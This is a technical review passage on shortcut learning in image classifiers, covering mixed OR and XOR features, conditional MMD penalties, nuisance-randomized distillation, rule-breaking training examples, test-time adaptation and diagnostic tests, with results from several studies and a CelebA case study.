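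A shortcut can dominate even in a model with fewer parameters than training examples, although researchers often attribute this kind of failure to networks with more. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, where they trained a linear classifier with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input was the label itself, another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and was scaled up by a factor of 10, and the other 298 were noise. The classifier could have reached zero loss with the first input alone.

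The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on a test set where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Its accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% on the others. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and fitted the exceptions through their noise. Because of the scaling, fitting the data this way takes smaller weights than using the correct input, so the max-margin solution favours it. Puli and colleagues prove this for cases where the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data.

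Their result is about ordinary training, but by the argument above, larger weights on the exceptions would not change where such training ends. None of this explains the OR-coloured digits, because Schrouff and colleagues generated that training set with equal cells and so used no weights. They mention weaker results from reweighting in very large networks only as a limitation on how far their findings apply to other ways of balancing.

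### Networks that mix core and shortcut features

Schrouff and colleagues call data with a mixed feature "entangled". A network's internal features can also be entangled, whether or not the data are, if each responds to both the core feature and the shortcut. A new last layer can then rely less on the shortcut only by also giving up some core information.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measure this with the Core Effect Percentage. They replace the core part of an image with the core part of another image, leave the rest as it is, and record how much the network's output changes. They then do the same for the shortcut part. The measure is the average of

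E_core / (E_core + E_shortcut) × 100%,

where E is the size of each change. A value near 100% means that the output depends almost entirely on the core part, and a value near 50% means that it depends about equally on both.

Each image in the main test joins a photograph, which determines the label, to a handwritten digit, which is the shortcut. All the models below start from a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and the last three also undergo some retraining on balanced data.

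| Training | Core Effect Percentage of the output |
|---|---|
| Data without the shortcut correlation | 95.6 |
| Ordinary training with the correlation | 69.9 |
| New last layer | 81.6 |
| New last layer and last convolutional layer | 85.7 |
| New last layer with attention | 95.2 |

Chew and Wang trace the problem to global average pooling, which averages each feature's map of responses across the image into a single number before the last layer. At individual points on these maps, the responses depended almost entirely on either the photograph or the digit, but after averaging, most features depended on both. Their method replaces the plain average with attention, which learns how much weight to give each location.

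Accuracy improved less than this measure did. On the minority examples, accuracy was 67.5% after ordinary training, 75.6% with a new last layer and 79.0% with attention. Group DRO, which trains the whole network, reached 78.9%. On Waterbirds, accuracy with attention was 74.6%, lower than with group DRO (76.7%) or subsampling (75.1%). However, attention was more accurate than the plain new last layer on all six datasets.

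Qiu and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite about internal features. In their experiments, including some with the same kind of joined images, largely separate sets of neurons encoded core and shortcut information, and they credit last-layer retraining's success to this separation. The two findings rest on different measurements. Qiu and colleagues fitted one linear layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the shortcut, and found that few neurons had large weights in both. A neuron without large weights in both can still change its response when either part of the image changes, which is what Chew and Wang measured.

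In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) studied skin-lesion photographs in which a coloured patch appears next to 47% of the benign lesions in training and none of the malignant ones. For each neuron, they calculated what share of the image region it responds to lies on the patch. In a ResNet-18, some neurons responded almost only to the patch, while others responded to the patch or the lesion, depending on the image. Vision transformers had no such clear set of patch neurons.

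For the test, Le and colleagues inserted patches next to malignant lesions. The ResNet-18 recognised 37% of these lesions as malignant. Removing the neurons that responded most strongly to the patch raised this to 40%, fitting a new last layer on balanced data raised it to 51%, and doing both raised it to 56%. The patches are an AND feature if, for example, only some clinics use them and only for benign lesions. Inserting them next to malignant lesions would then be a rule change, like recolouring the digits. These figures don't show whether the low accuracy comes from entangled neurons, from the absence of malignant lesions with patches in the original training data, or from both.

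Attention is also limited when features are mixed in the image, as with fur colour, which occupies the same pixels as the bear. Chew and Wang tested their method on coloured digits, where the core feature and shortcut overlapped completely, and it did no better than a plain new last layer. In the OR-coloured images, the noise is at the top, separate from most of the digit, so attention could learn to exclude it. But balanced training does not train it to do so, because the colour still helps predict the label. Even though the least-squares calculation assumed that the network encodes S and Z perfectly separately, the new layer still gave S a weight of 1 under OR.

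## Training objectives and data that remove mixed features

A mixed feature lowers the loss even on balanced data, so a network trained in the ordinary way on that data learns to use it. To make the network ignore the feature, a developer must change the loss or add examples in which the feature does not follow its rule. Alternatively, the developer can let the network use the feature and correct for it when the classifier is in use.

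### Penalising dependence on the group attribute

A developer can push a network towards equalized odds by adding a penalty that grows when the output depends on the group attribute among examples with the same label. For this penalty, Schrouff and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function from a chosen class. If the class is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

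The usual estimate compares pairs of outputs with a kernel, k(u, v) = exp(−γ(u−v)²), which is 1 for equal outputs and close to 0 for very different ones. If a and a′ are outputs from the group with Z = 0, and b and b′ from the group with Z = 1, then

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b).

MMD² detects differences between groups even when their average outputs are the same. In the hospital example with a visible group attribute, the classifier outputs 1/2 for everyone in intensive care, and 0 or 1 equally often for everyone else. Both groups average 1/2, but with γ = 4 the MMD² between them is 0.77.

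The conditional version of the penalty compares the groups separately among examples with Y = 0 and examples with Y = 1. The training loss is the prediction loss plus λ times the sum of the two results, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A classifier with a conditional penalty of zero is risk-invariant even if the input contains a mixed feature, because the earlier proof for a classifier that uses only the core part applies to any output f that is independent of Z given Y. Makar and colleagues prove a related result for small nonzero penalties. If the MMD between the two groups' representations is at most τ on balanced data, the loss under any correlation shift exceeds the balanced loss by less than 2τ. The proof assumes that the representation determines the label exactly.

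Weighting the cells doesn't change P(f|y,z), so a classifier with zero penalty on the original data also has zero penalty on balanced data. Schrouff and colleagues therefore consider balancing unnecessary but harmless in theory when the label causes the input and the penalty is already in place.

This penalty discourages the model from using OR features. Among the OR-coloured digits with Y = 0, the noise is red when Z = 0 and blue when Z = 1. The digit shapes are similar in both groups, so an output that depended on the colour would differ between them. The developer needs the label and group attribute of each training example, but not the value of S. The model loses whatever the feature contributed to prediction. With a core feature that is right 90% of the time and a hidden group attribute, ignoring an exact OR feature raises the loss on balanced data from 0.228 to 0.325.

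Schrouff and colleagues trained the network for OR-coloured digits on balanced data at 14 penalty strengths from 0 to 10, with five runs at each. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was zero. At medium strengths it improved markedly, and accuracy on the recoloured test images came close to accuracy on the training distribution. At high strengths the penalty outweighed the prediction loss. The test images followed a different colour rule, so the penalty made the network robust to a rule change as well as a correlation shift. This makes sense for an OR feature, because the network can satisfy the penalty only by not using the colour. The penalty made little difference in the original experiment, where the colour followed Z alone and balancing already worked.

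Accuracy on held-out balanced data is a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be, because using the colour raises that accuracy. Makar and colleagues first discard every model whose MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest. They use held-out data because a network can keep the penalty low on its training examples but not on new ones. With very few minority examples, though, the significance test could easily miss a real dependence.

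The penalty covers only the attribute the developer recorded. In the experiment with a second shortcut, a green cross that was usually on one side for Y = 1 and on the other for Y = 0, adding the penalty worsened the results. Accuracy on the training distribution levelled off, but accuracy was low on the unrelated test set and at chance for the worst group. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the network relied on the cross alone.

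They attribute this to the cross being related to both the label and the group attribute. The original data suggest a simpler account, in which the cross depends only on the label. The correlations of colour and cross with the label are about 0.85 and −0.70, and their product matches the reported correlation of −0.60 between colour and cross. Under this account, using either the cross or the digit would incur no penalty, so the penalty does not explain why the network stopped using the digits. The account does not predict the correlation of −0.16 that remained after balancing.

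### The XOR combination has no penalty

Suppose the input shows both an XOR feature S and the group attribute Z, as in the generated bird pictures. A network can then compute S ⊕ Z (⊕ stands for XOR), which equals the label Y in every example. This output is constant among examples with the same label, so it is independent of Z given Y, and the conditional penalty is zero at any strength. The prediction loss is also zero. If the bird's shape predicts the label correctly only 90% of the time, training with the penalty favours S ⊕ Z over the shape.

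A stricter penalty on the same outputs doesn't help. Even if the developer has recorded S and requires independence from S as well, the output still passes because it is constant given the label. A penalty on an internal layer can work if S and Z are separate features there, because those features depend on Z within each label. But training can also lower that penalty by moving the XOR to an earlier layer.

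The combination is the binary counterpart of the sum x₁ + x₂ in the Gaussian example, since Z cancels in both. It satisfies counterfactual invariance as long as the rule stays fixed, because changing the background would also change S. It is a good predictor for a developer who expects only correlation shifts, and the penalty fails only if the rule can change.

Makar and colleagues use a weaker, marginal penalty, which requires only that the representation be independent of Z. They apply it to balanced data and assume that the label influences the input only through a core part that the classifier can fully recover. Without that assumption, the marginal penalty can miss an XOR feature even when Z is hidden. If the labels are equally common in the balanced data, S is 1 in half of each group and is therefore independent of Z. But S still predicts the label if Z = 1 in only 20% of the balanced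 examples. A classifier can then use S without incurring the marginal penalty, although its loss rises sharply in a population where Z = 1 is common. The conditional penalty penalizes the use of S, because S equals Z when Y = 0 and is its opposite when Y = 1.

Schrouff and colleagues use an equivalent example to prove that balancing with the marginal penalty does not guarantee equalized odds or predictive parity. Balancing with the conditional penalty guarantees both, as well as demographic parity.

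### When balancing makes a penalty harmful

The right penalty depends on the causal direction of the task. When the input causes the label, the core part can be independent of the group attribute overall but dependent on it within each label. On the invented review site, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are detailed, but among helpful reviews the shares are 64% and 83%. A conditional penalty would therefore discourage the classifier from using detail, the core part. Veitch and colleagues recommend the marginal penalty for such tasks.

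On the original reviews, the marginal penalty does not discourage a classifier from using detail. A classifier that outputs 0.7 for detailed reviews and 0.3 for brief ones has an average output of 0.5 for both positive and negative reviews. Joint balancing changes the share of detailed reviews to 40% among positive reviews and 60% among negative ones, so the averages become 0.46 and 0.54. The penalty now pushes the outputs for detailed and brief reviews together, and a classifier that uses only detail can reach zero penalty only by making them equal.

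Schrouff and colleagues observed this kind of interference in their Amazon experiment. Medium and high penalties made accuracy nearly constant across correlation shifts for models trained on the original data, but medium penalties made it less constant for models trained on balanced data. For this graph, they advise using the penalty without first balancing the data, so a developer who is unsure of the causal direction can't apply both just to be safe.

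### NuRD step by step

Puli and colleagues propose nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD) for data with mixed features. NuRD first approximates the balanced distribution, then learns a representation on it.

The first stage has two versions. Reweighting-NuRD gives each example the weight P(y)/P(y|z). When the group attribute is complex, such as the border of an image, a neural network has to estimate P(y|z). If that network memorises its training examples, it assigns probability 1 to every correct label, so the weights depend only on the label and the correlation remains. To prevent this, the developer splits the data into parts and calculates the weights for each part with a network trained on the others. Generative-NuRD instead trains a model of P(x|y,z), draws labels and group attributes independently, and generates an input for each pair.

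The second stage trains a representation r(x) and a classifier on top of it to maximise

E[ln p(y | r(x))] − λ I([y, r(x)]; z),

where the expectation and the mutual information refer to balanced data. The first term rewards accurate prediction, and the second penalises any dependence between the group attribute and the pair of label and representation.

Mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so NuRD estimates it with a second network, called a critic. The critic receives a label, a representation and a group attribute, and learns to distinguish real triples from ones in which the group attribute comes from another example. If d is its estimated probability that a triple is real, the average of ln(d/(1−d)) over real triples estimates the mutual information. If the critic cannot tell the two apart, d is 1/2 and the estimate is zero. Training alternates between updating the critic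 for one or two passes over the data and updating the representation once, on a single batch. Puli and colleagues set λ to 1 in all their experiments and advise using the largest value at which training remains stable and the model still predicts better than it would without the input.

This penalty is stronger than the uncorrelating condition requires. A penalty on I(y; z | r(x)) alone would match that condition, but training can get stuck at a local maximum. In the Gaussian example with λ = 20, one such maximum is the difference x₂ − x₁, which carries no information about the label. Adding a little information about the label would improve prediction, but the penalty on the resulting dependence would outweigh the improvement. Also requiring the representation to be independent of the group attribute removes such solutions.

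The stronger penalty is closely related to the conditional MMD. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I([y, r]; z) = I(y; z) + I(r; z | y),

and the first term is zero on balanced data. What remains is the dependence of the representation on the group attribute within each label, so this penalty and the conditional MMD are zero under the same condition. NuRD therefore removes an OR feature, but not an XOR combination with a visible group attribute. Since it looks for the permitted representation with the most information about the label, it should prefer S ⊕ Z to any imperfect core feature.

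### How well NuRD worked

Puli and colleagues tested NuRD on four datasets in which the correlation between label and group attribute reversed after training. The labels were about equally common, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The table shows the percent accuracy of reweighting-NuRD.

| Data | Ordinary, training correlation | NuRD, training correlation | Ordinary, reversed | NuRD, reversed | Reference, reversed |
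|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian features | 84 | 71 | 39 | 58 | 62 |
| Coloured digits | 90 | 75 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| Waterbirds | 91 | 85 | 66 | 83 | 90 |
| Chest X-rays | 89 | 75 | 37 | 61 | none |

For the Gaussian features, the reference is the best linear uncorrelating representation. For the coloured digits, it is the highest accuracy that the digit alone allows, and for Waterbirds, it is a model trained on data without the correlation. The chest X-rays have no reference because nobody has recorded all the factors that link the pixels to the label. NuRD lost 6 to 15 percentage points of accuracy under the training correlation and gained 17 to 65 points when the correlation was reversed. Puli and colleagues consider the accuracy on X-rays too low for clinical use.

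Only the Gaussian data contain a mixed feature by design. The digits' colours depend on the group attribute alone, and the Waterbirds images are birds pasted onto backgrounds, so balancing alone should be enough for a perfect learner on both. The X-rays may contain a mixed feature. NuRD uses the image border as their group attribute, and the border shows no lungs but carries traces of the scanner. Hospital departments can use different scanners for different patients, as the invented hospital did with its portable machine.

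The main comparison, between NuRD and ordinary training, doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the critic. For the Gaussian data, the best possible classifiers are simple enough to calculate. The label Y is 0 or 1, and Z has mean a when Y = 1 and mean −a when Y = 0, with a = 0.5 in the training data and a = −0.9 in the test data.

| Classifier | a = 0.5 | a = 0 | a = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
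| Best for the training data (calculated) | 85 | 72 | 39 |
| Best for balanced data (calculated) | 84 | 73 | 44 |
| Reweighting-NuRD (reported) | 71 | 66 | 58 |
| Sum of the two features (calculated) | 63 | 63 | 63 |

The first row closely matches the 84% and 39% reported for ordinary training. Even with unlimited data and a perfect learner, balancing alone would have raised test accuracy only to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. NuRD's 58% is therefore good evidence that the critic stage can reduce reliance on a mixed feature. Some reliance remained, since NuRD's accuracy differed across the three columns, and a risk-invariant classifier would have had about the same accuracy in all of them.

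Enforcing the stronger condition can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the input contains an exact OR feature S, the group attribute Z and a 90% core feature. The full input is then uncorrelating, and the best classifier uses S to determine the label whenever Z = 0. Its loss on balanced data is 0.163, and no correlation shift can raise it above 0.325. Under the condition that NuRD enforces, the classifier can use only the core feature, so its loss is always 0.325.

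Counterfactual invariance has the same drawback. Puli and colleagues show that every counterfactually invariant representation is uncorrelating, but not the reverse. On balanced data, counterfactual invariance implies the condition that NuRD enforces, so the algorithm is closer to counterfactual invariance than the theory of uncorrelating representations suggests. NuRD's advantage is that it can handle a group attribute with very many values, such as the border of an image. Methods that compare groups directly cannot use the border as the group attribute, because almost every image would be its own group.

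### Examples that break the rule

An XOR combination predicts the label only as long as S follows its rule. Adding training examples that break the rule makes the combination less predictive, which favors learning the core feature. Developers can collect such examples, for instance X-rays that show a chest drain but no pneumothorax, or create them by editing or generating inputs.

A few exceptions are sometimes enough. Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026) found this in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* when they trained networks to predict an event's sound from video. In their simplest experiment, each example has one of eight events and one of eight appearances. The sound depends on the event and on the scene, which the network also receives, but not on the appearance. The appearance matches the event with probability ρ and is otherwise random. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted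 sound when appearance and event are unrelated. The second column assumes that random appearances are equally likely.

| ρ in training | Training examples without a match | Ordinary training | With edited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 43.8% | 0.0013 | 0.0020 |
| 0.90 | 8.8% | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| 0.95 | 4.4% | 0.0026 | 0.0021 |
| 1.00 | none | 0.1816 | 0.0020 |

With ordinary training, error rises about seventyfold between ρ = 0.95 and ρ = 1. At ρ = 1, appearance and event predict the sound equally well in the training data, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them.

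Two aspects of the design limit what this implies for mixed features: appearance is a group-only shortcut, and the video shows the event clearly enough to predict the sound almost perfectly. If the core feature were weaker, a few exceptions to the shortcut would not be enough to make the best classifier follow the core feature. Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time and an XOR rule fails at random in 5% of the examples. The combination S ⊕ Z then gives odds of 19 to 1, and the core feature gives 9 to 1, so the best classifier follows the combination whenever they disagree. It follows the core feature instead only if the rule fails in more than 10% of the examples, and it ignores the combination entirely only if the rule fails in half of them.

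Editing can supply as many exceptions as the developer needs. For the last column of the table, Xu and colleagues replaced the appearance in each example, kept the event, and penalised the squared difference between the model's predictions for the original and edited versions. This consistency penalty compares two versions of the same example, whereas the MMD compares two groups of examples. Training on the edited examples with their original sounds worked equally well, with no significant difference between the errors (0.0011 and 0.0012). The consistency penalty was better only when most examples had no recorded sound, because it does not need one.

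In a more realistic test, the event was a handwritten digit, the appearance was its colour, and the sound was an artificial tone whose pitch depended on the digit. Each digit had its own colour in training. When the colours changed, an ordinary network produced the right tone 16% of the time, compared with 93% for one trained with recoloured digits. Training with recoloured digits lowered accuracy on the original colours only from 100% to 98%.

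A consistency penalty discourages a network from using a mixed feature only if the edit changes that feature. In the generated bird pictures, the developer could remove the generator's traces but keep the bird and background, or swap the background but keep the traces. Either edit changes S ⊕ Z without changing the bird, so a network that uses S ⊕ Z changes its answer. If the edit swapped the background and also updated the traces according to the old rule, S ⊕ Z would stay the same and the penalty would be zero.

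The next table applies this to a core feature that matches the label 90% of the time, a visible group attribute, and label-group cells of equal size. It shows the best classifier's accuracy in percent. The rule-breaking examples make S independent of the combination of label and group attribute. After the rule change, the OR feature depends only on Z, as in the recoloured digits, and the XOR feature is random.

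| Training | OR, rule holds | OR, rule changes | XOR, rule holds | XOR, rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing only | 95 | 70 | 100 | 50 |
| Balancing with a conditional penalty | 90 | 90 | 100 | 50 |
| Enough rule-breaking examples | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Of these approaches, only rule-breaking examples protect against a change in the XOR rule. They require more knowledge than the others, because the developer must know what the mixed feature is and be able to change it without affecting the core feature. For example, a developer who edits a chest drain out of an X-ray must leave every sign of the pneumothorax in place.

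An image generator does not remove the need for this knowledge. Generative-NuRD learns P(x|y,z) from the training data, and the rule for S is part of that distribution. An accurate generator therefore reproduces the rule, and its images only rebalance the cells. An inaccurate one can introduce other problems. On chest X-rays, generative-NuRD was right on 90% of its held-out generated images but only 41% of the real test images. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on generated images did no better than chance on real ones. Puli and colleagues suggest that the generated images may have been too poor, or that the generator may have largely ignored the group attribute.

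Evidence from a large pretrained model is also less encouraging than the controlled experiments. Xu and colleagues edited 24 videos and ran them through MMAudio, a model that generates sound for video. Removing the colour changed the type of sound in 62% of cases, but adding random noise of the same magnitude changed it in 60%. The model was therefore sensitive to edits in general, so the test does not show a colour shortcut.

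They then fine-tuned the model to give the same result for recoloured videos. On separate test videos, removing the colour changed 54% of the sounds, down from 71% before fine-tuning. However, sensitivity to swapping the colour channels hardly changed, and sensitivity to playing the video backwards, which can matter for the sound, fell from 58% to 43%. The training had made the model less responsive to its input overall.

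Editing also has to cover every shortcut. Xu and colleagues prove that if several attributes each predict the event perfectly, the network can still rely on any that the edits leave unchanged. They consider unknown shortcuts the main open problem for this approach.

### Using the group attribute after training

The methods so far use the group attribute only in training. If it is also available when the classifier is used, the developer can train on balanced data with the group attribute as an extra input. The input and group attribute together always form an uncorrelating representation, and Puli and colleagues prove that no other uncorrelating representation does better under any correlation shift. They note that an existing method, shift-stable prediction, works this way.

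With a 90% core feature, this classifier's loss is 0.325 times the share of examples with Z = 1 under OR, and zero under XOR. The classifier gives up no accuracy on balanced data, but it is not protected if the rule changes. Under OR it also violates equalized odds, because its predictions are more accurate for one group. If the group attribute is a patient's sex, the developer may not want to use it or may not be allowed to.

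A classifier can do better still if the developer knows how common each cell is in the new population. Let P be the training distribution and P′ the new one. If a correlation shift has changed only the shares of the cells, Bayes' rule gives

P′(y, z | x) ∝ P(y, z | x) × P′(y, z) / P(y, z).

The developer trains a network to predict the cell, meaning the combination of label and group. They multiply each of its four probabilities by the ratio of that cell's share in the new population to its share in the training data, rescale the results to sum to 1, and add up the two cells for each label. Test-time label-shift adaptation, a method by Sun and colleagues that Schrouff and colleagues cite, is based on this idea. It estimates the new shares from unlabelled inputs, so nobody has to record the group attribute in the new population. It starts with a guess at the shares, calculates each input's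 cell probabilities, averages them to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing.

For an OR feature with a hidden group attribute and equally common labels, r = P(Z=1 | Y=0) is easy to estimate from the share of inputs with S = 1, which is (1+r)/2. The adjusted output for S = 1 is 1/(1+r). At r = 0.9, the adjusted classifier's loss is 0.66, compared with 0.70 for the classifier trained on balanced data. At r = 0, its loss is zero, compared with 0.20.

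For an XOR feature with a hidden group attribute, counting is not enough. These three populations have equally common labels and the same share of inputs with S = 1:

| P(Z=1 given Y=0) | P(Z=1 given Y=1) | Share with S=1 | P(Y=1 given S=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

From S alone, the developer can't tell whether S = 1 implies Y = 1, implies Y = 0 or gives no information about the label. A core feature resolves this by showing which label is more common among inputs with S = 1. The precision of that estimate depends on how well the core feature predicts the label and on the number of inputs. If the input also shows the group attribute Z, S and Z together determine the label, and there is nothing to adjust.

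Adaptation can worsen the errors caused by a rule change. Suppose the hospital stops using the portable machine outside intensive care, so that S now equals Z, and half of the patients with each label are in intensive care. Because S = 1 in half of the images, the method estimates that r = 0. Under that estimate, a portable X-ray would prove pneumonia, so the method assigns every intensive-care patient a probability of 1 instead of 2/3.

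## How to tell a mixed feature from other causes of failure

A developer rarely knows in advance that the data contain a mixed feature. The usual first sign is that a classifier trained on balanced data still does much worse in one cell than in the others. At least four causes can produce this gap, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Effect of more balanced data | What should close the gap |
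|---|---|---|
| Mixed feature | Gap remains | A conditional penalty or examples that break the rule |
| Second shortcut, tied to another attribute | Gap remains | Balancing on that attribute as well |
| Entangled representation | Gap may remain | Better internal features, for example from pre-training |
| Too little data | Gap shrinks | More data |

The causes can also occur together. An XOR feature with a visible group attribute may produce no gap at all.

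Worst-group accuracy can also fail to reveal that a classifier uses an OR feature. Suppose a classifier receives an exact OR feature and a core feature that is right 90% of the time, but not the group attribute. On balanced data, the best classifier is right for every patient who has no pneumonia and is outside intensive care, and for 90% of patients in each other cell. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 90%, the same as for a classifier that uses only the core feature. The log loss in each cell distinguishes the two. For the best classifier, it is 0 for patients without pneumonia outside intensive care, 0.22 in both pneumonia cells and 0.48 for intensive-care patients without pneumonia. For the core-only classifier, it is 0.325 in all four cells.

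Lack of data is the easiest cause to check. Delzer and Bender found that networks with poor test accuracy on minority cells often classified the minority training examples perfectly, which they attribute to overfitting. The effect was particularly strong when two cells were rare instead of one. But a large network can memorise its training set whatever the cause of the accuracy gap, so a perfect training score does not show that lack of data is the cause. A better check is to train on a quarter, a half and all of the balanced data. If the gap is still shrinking when all the data is used, more data should help.

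### Does the group attribute add information?

The condition that Puli and colleagues use to define an uncorrelating representation suggests a test, because knowing the group attribute should improve the predictions of a classifier that uses a mixed feature. The developer trains one predictor on the input X and another on X and Z together, both on balanced data, and compares their average log loss on balanced held-out data. The drop in loss estimates the conditional mutual information

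I(Y;Z|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. With equal cells, exact rules and perfect predictors, the results in bits are:

| Input X | Loss without Z | Loss with Z | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR feature | 0.689 | 0.500 | 0.189 |
| XOR feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR feature and 90% core feature | 0.329 | 0.234 | 0.095 |
| XOR feature and 90% core feature | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
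| OR feature and group attribute | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| XOR feature and group attribute | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test needs little held-out data if the predictors are good. With about 85 examples, the expected drop in the third row is twice its standard error. However, a poorly trained predictor can create or hide a difference of this size. The held-out data must also be balanced, because otherwise the group attribute predicts the label by itself.

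A positive result can have causes other than a feature like OR or XOR. Suppose one hospital takes sharper X-rays than another, so that the same sign of disease is correct 90% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. If the predictor cannot otherwise identify the hospital, adding that information lets it weight the sign by its reliability, and the loss drops by 0.091 bits, almost the same as in the third row. Strictly speaking, such a sign is a mixed feature, since its distribution depends on both label and group, but the remedy is better images. A second shortcut can also give a positive result if it depends on the group attribute among examples with the same label.

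The test gives zero when the input already shows the group attribute, because the second predictor then gains no information. The more of the attribute the input shows, the less adding it reduces the loss. This is a serious limitation for medical images, which often reveal the patient's group. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) reports how well models predict sex, age group and self-reported race from tissue slides. Even when training grouped the slides by diagnostic context, the average AUROC was 0.697 for sex, 0.653 for age group and 0.594 for race, where 0.5 is chance. For age group in breast tissue, it was 0.816.

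Hiding the group attribute can make the test informative again. For the generated bird pictures, the developer could crop each picture to the bird and train both predictors on the crops. Cropping removes the background but may keep the generator's traces. A large drop in loss would then show that the data contain a mixed feature, but not that the original network uses it, because the test trains new predictors. To test the network itself, the developer can replace X with the network's output. But a network that computes S ⊕ Z outputs the label exactly, so the drop in loss is again zero.

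### Unique information and synergy

Partial information decomposition gives a more detailed account of the same quantity. It splits the information that two variables carry about the label into four parts: the unique information in each variable, the redundancy and the synergy. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, apply this to spurious correlations. With B for the spurious feature and F for the core feature,

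I(Y;B,F) = Uni(B) + Uni(F) + Red + Syn.

Uni(B) is a proposed measure of how spurious a dataset is. It is the smallest value of I(Y;B|F) among all distributions in which the label Y has the same relation to B, and the same relation to the core feature F, as in the real data. It is zero exactly when adding random noise to F could produce a variable that is as informative about Y as B is.

Halder and colleagues prove that Uni(B) cannot exceed I(Y;B), the information that the spurious feature carries about the label by itself. They list this as a desirable property, but it means that the measure does not detect an XOR feature. When the cells are equal in size, the feature S alone carries no information about the label, so its unique information is zero. The group attribute alone carries none either, so the two have no shared information, and the whole bit is synergy, which is available only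 from S and the group attribute together.

An identity in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) connects this to the previous test. For any input X, I(Y;Z|X) equals the unique information in Z plus the synergy between Z and X. On balanced data, Z alone carries no information about the label, so its unique information is zero and the drop in log loss measures only the synergy. An OR feature has 0.311 bits of unique information and 0.189 bits of synergy with Z, while an XOR feature has no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

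To apply the measure to images, Halder and colleagues used a neural network to compress the foreground and background into clusters, then counted how often each combination occurred with each label. The table shows their results, with information in bits and worst-group accuracy in percent. Each image in Dominoes 1.0 and 2.0 joins a picture of a car or truck to a handwritten digit, and the two datasets differ in the strength of the correlation.

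| Dataset | Unique information in background, before → after balancing | Synergy, before → after | Worst-group accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.167 → 0.0001 | 0.018 → 0.023 | 29.8 → 86.6 |
| Dominoes 1.0 | 0.173 → 0.0002 | 0.007 → 0.015 | 90.7 → 91.4 |
| Dominoes 2.0 | 0.562 → 0.246 | 0.006 → 0.023 | 79.8 → 86.9 |

Balancing lowered the unique information in all three datasets and slightly raised the synergy. The rise is too small to suggest a mixed feature, and the estimates look unreliable. For balanced Waterbirds, the four parts add up to 0.035 bits. A classifier that is right at least 86.6% of the time in every cell must extract at least 0.43 bits about the label, so the clusters had lost more than nine tenths of the information. In balanced Dominoes 2.0, the digit should carry no information about the vehicle, yet the estimate is 0.246 bits. Halder and colleagues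 warn that a small change in the dataset can change the values greatly, and that the developer must already know which features are core and which are spurious.

### Elimination on CelebA

Schrouff and colleagues try to identify the cause of a failure by applying remedies one at a time. In their case study, a VGG, a type of convolutional network, detects blond hair in CelebA portraits, with perceived gender as the group attribute. They trained it on the original data and on a balanced sample of 4,096 portraits, and tested it on a balanced set of 400. They assumed that the label causes the input.

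The balanced network still had a gap between average and worst-group accuracy. The first suspected cause was an entangled representation, so the network was pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Accuracy rose, but the equalized-odds gap did not clearly fall. The network was then trained on the original data with the conditional penalty to test for a mixed feature or a second confounder. With a mixed feature, performance was expected to level off as the network learned to use only the core feature, whereas a second confounder was expected to make worst-group accuracy fall sharply.

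| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy of a probe for gender | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.791 | 0.314 | 0.868 | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 0.839 | 0.674 | 0.709 | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, pre-trained | 0.874 | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.111 |
| Original data with penalty | 0.813 | 0.146 | 0.630 | 0.001 |

Performance levelled off and worst-group accuracy was poor. Schrouff and colleagues interpret both as effects of another confounder, and suggest balancing on all the recorded attributes next.

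The gap after balancing is probably real. If the test set had 100 portraits per cell and the network's true accuracy was 0.84 in each, the worst cell would score about 0.80 by chance, well above the observed 0.674. The cause of the gap is much less certain.

The figures for the penalty are hard to reconcile. If the four cells were equal in size, a worst-group accuracy of 0.146 would limit average accuracy to (3 + 0.146)/4 = 0.787, but the table gives 0.813. The limit falls to 0.573 if worst-group accuracy is the minimum over the two genders, as in the paper's formula. Either the cells were unequal or one of the numbers is wrong.

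An equalized-odds gap of 0.001 also suggests that the penalised network gave nearly the same output for every portrait. With 100 portraits per cell, a perfectly fair network that answered only 0 or 1 and was right 80% of the time would have a gap of about 0.045 by chance. If the test set kept the full dataset's 15% share of blond people, a network that called nobody blond would have an accuracy of 0.85.

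Schrouff and colleagues mention that using the penalty when there is another confounder can lead to constant predictions. A penalty that is too strong or too noisy can also cause them. Based on counts from Idrissi and colleagues, a random batch of 256 original portraits contains only about two blond men, so the penalty for blond hair would depend on a comparison with those two.

The theory also does not predict that a second confounder should make worst-group accuracy collapse. If the other attribute's trace depends on gender among people with the same hair colour, the penalty discourages its use. Otherwise, the penalty does not favour the trace over the hair, just as it did not favour the green cross over the digits. The main reason to expect a collapse is that earlier experiment.

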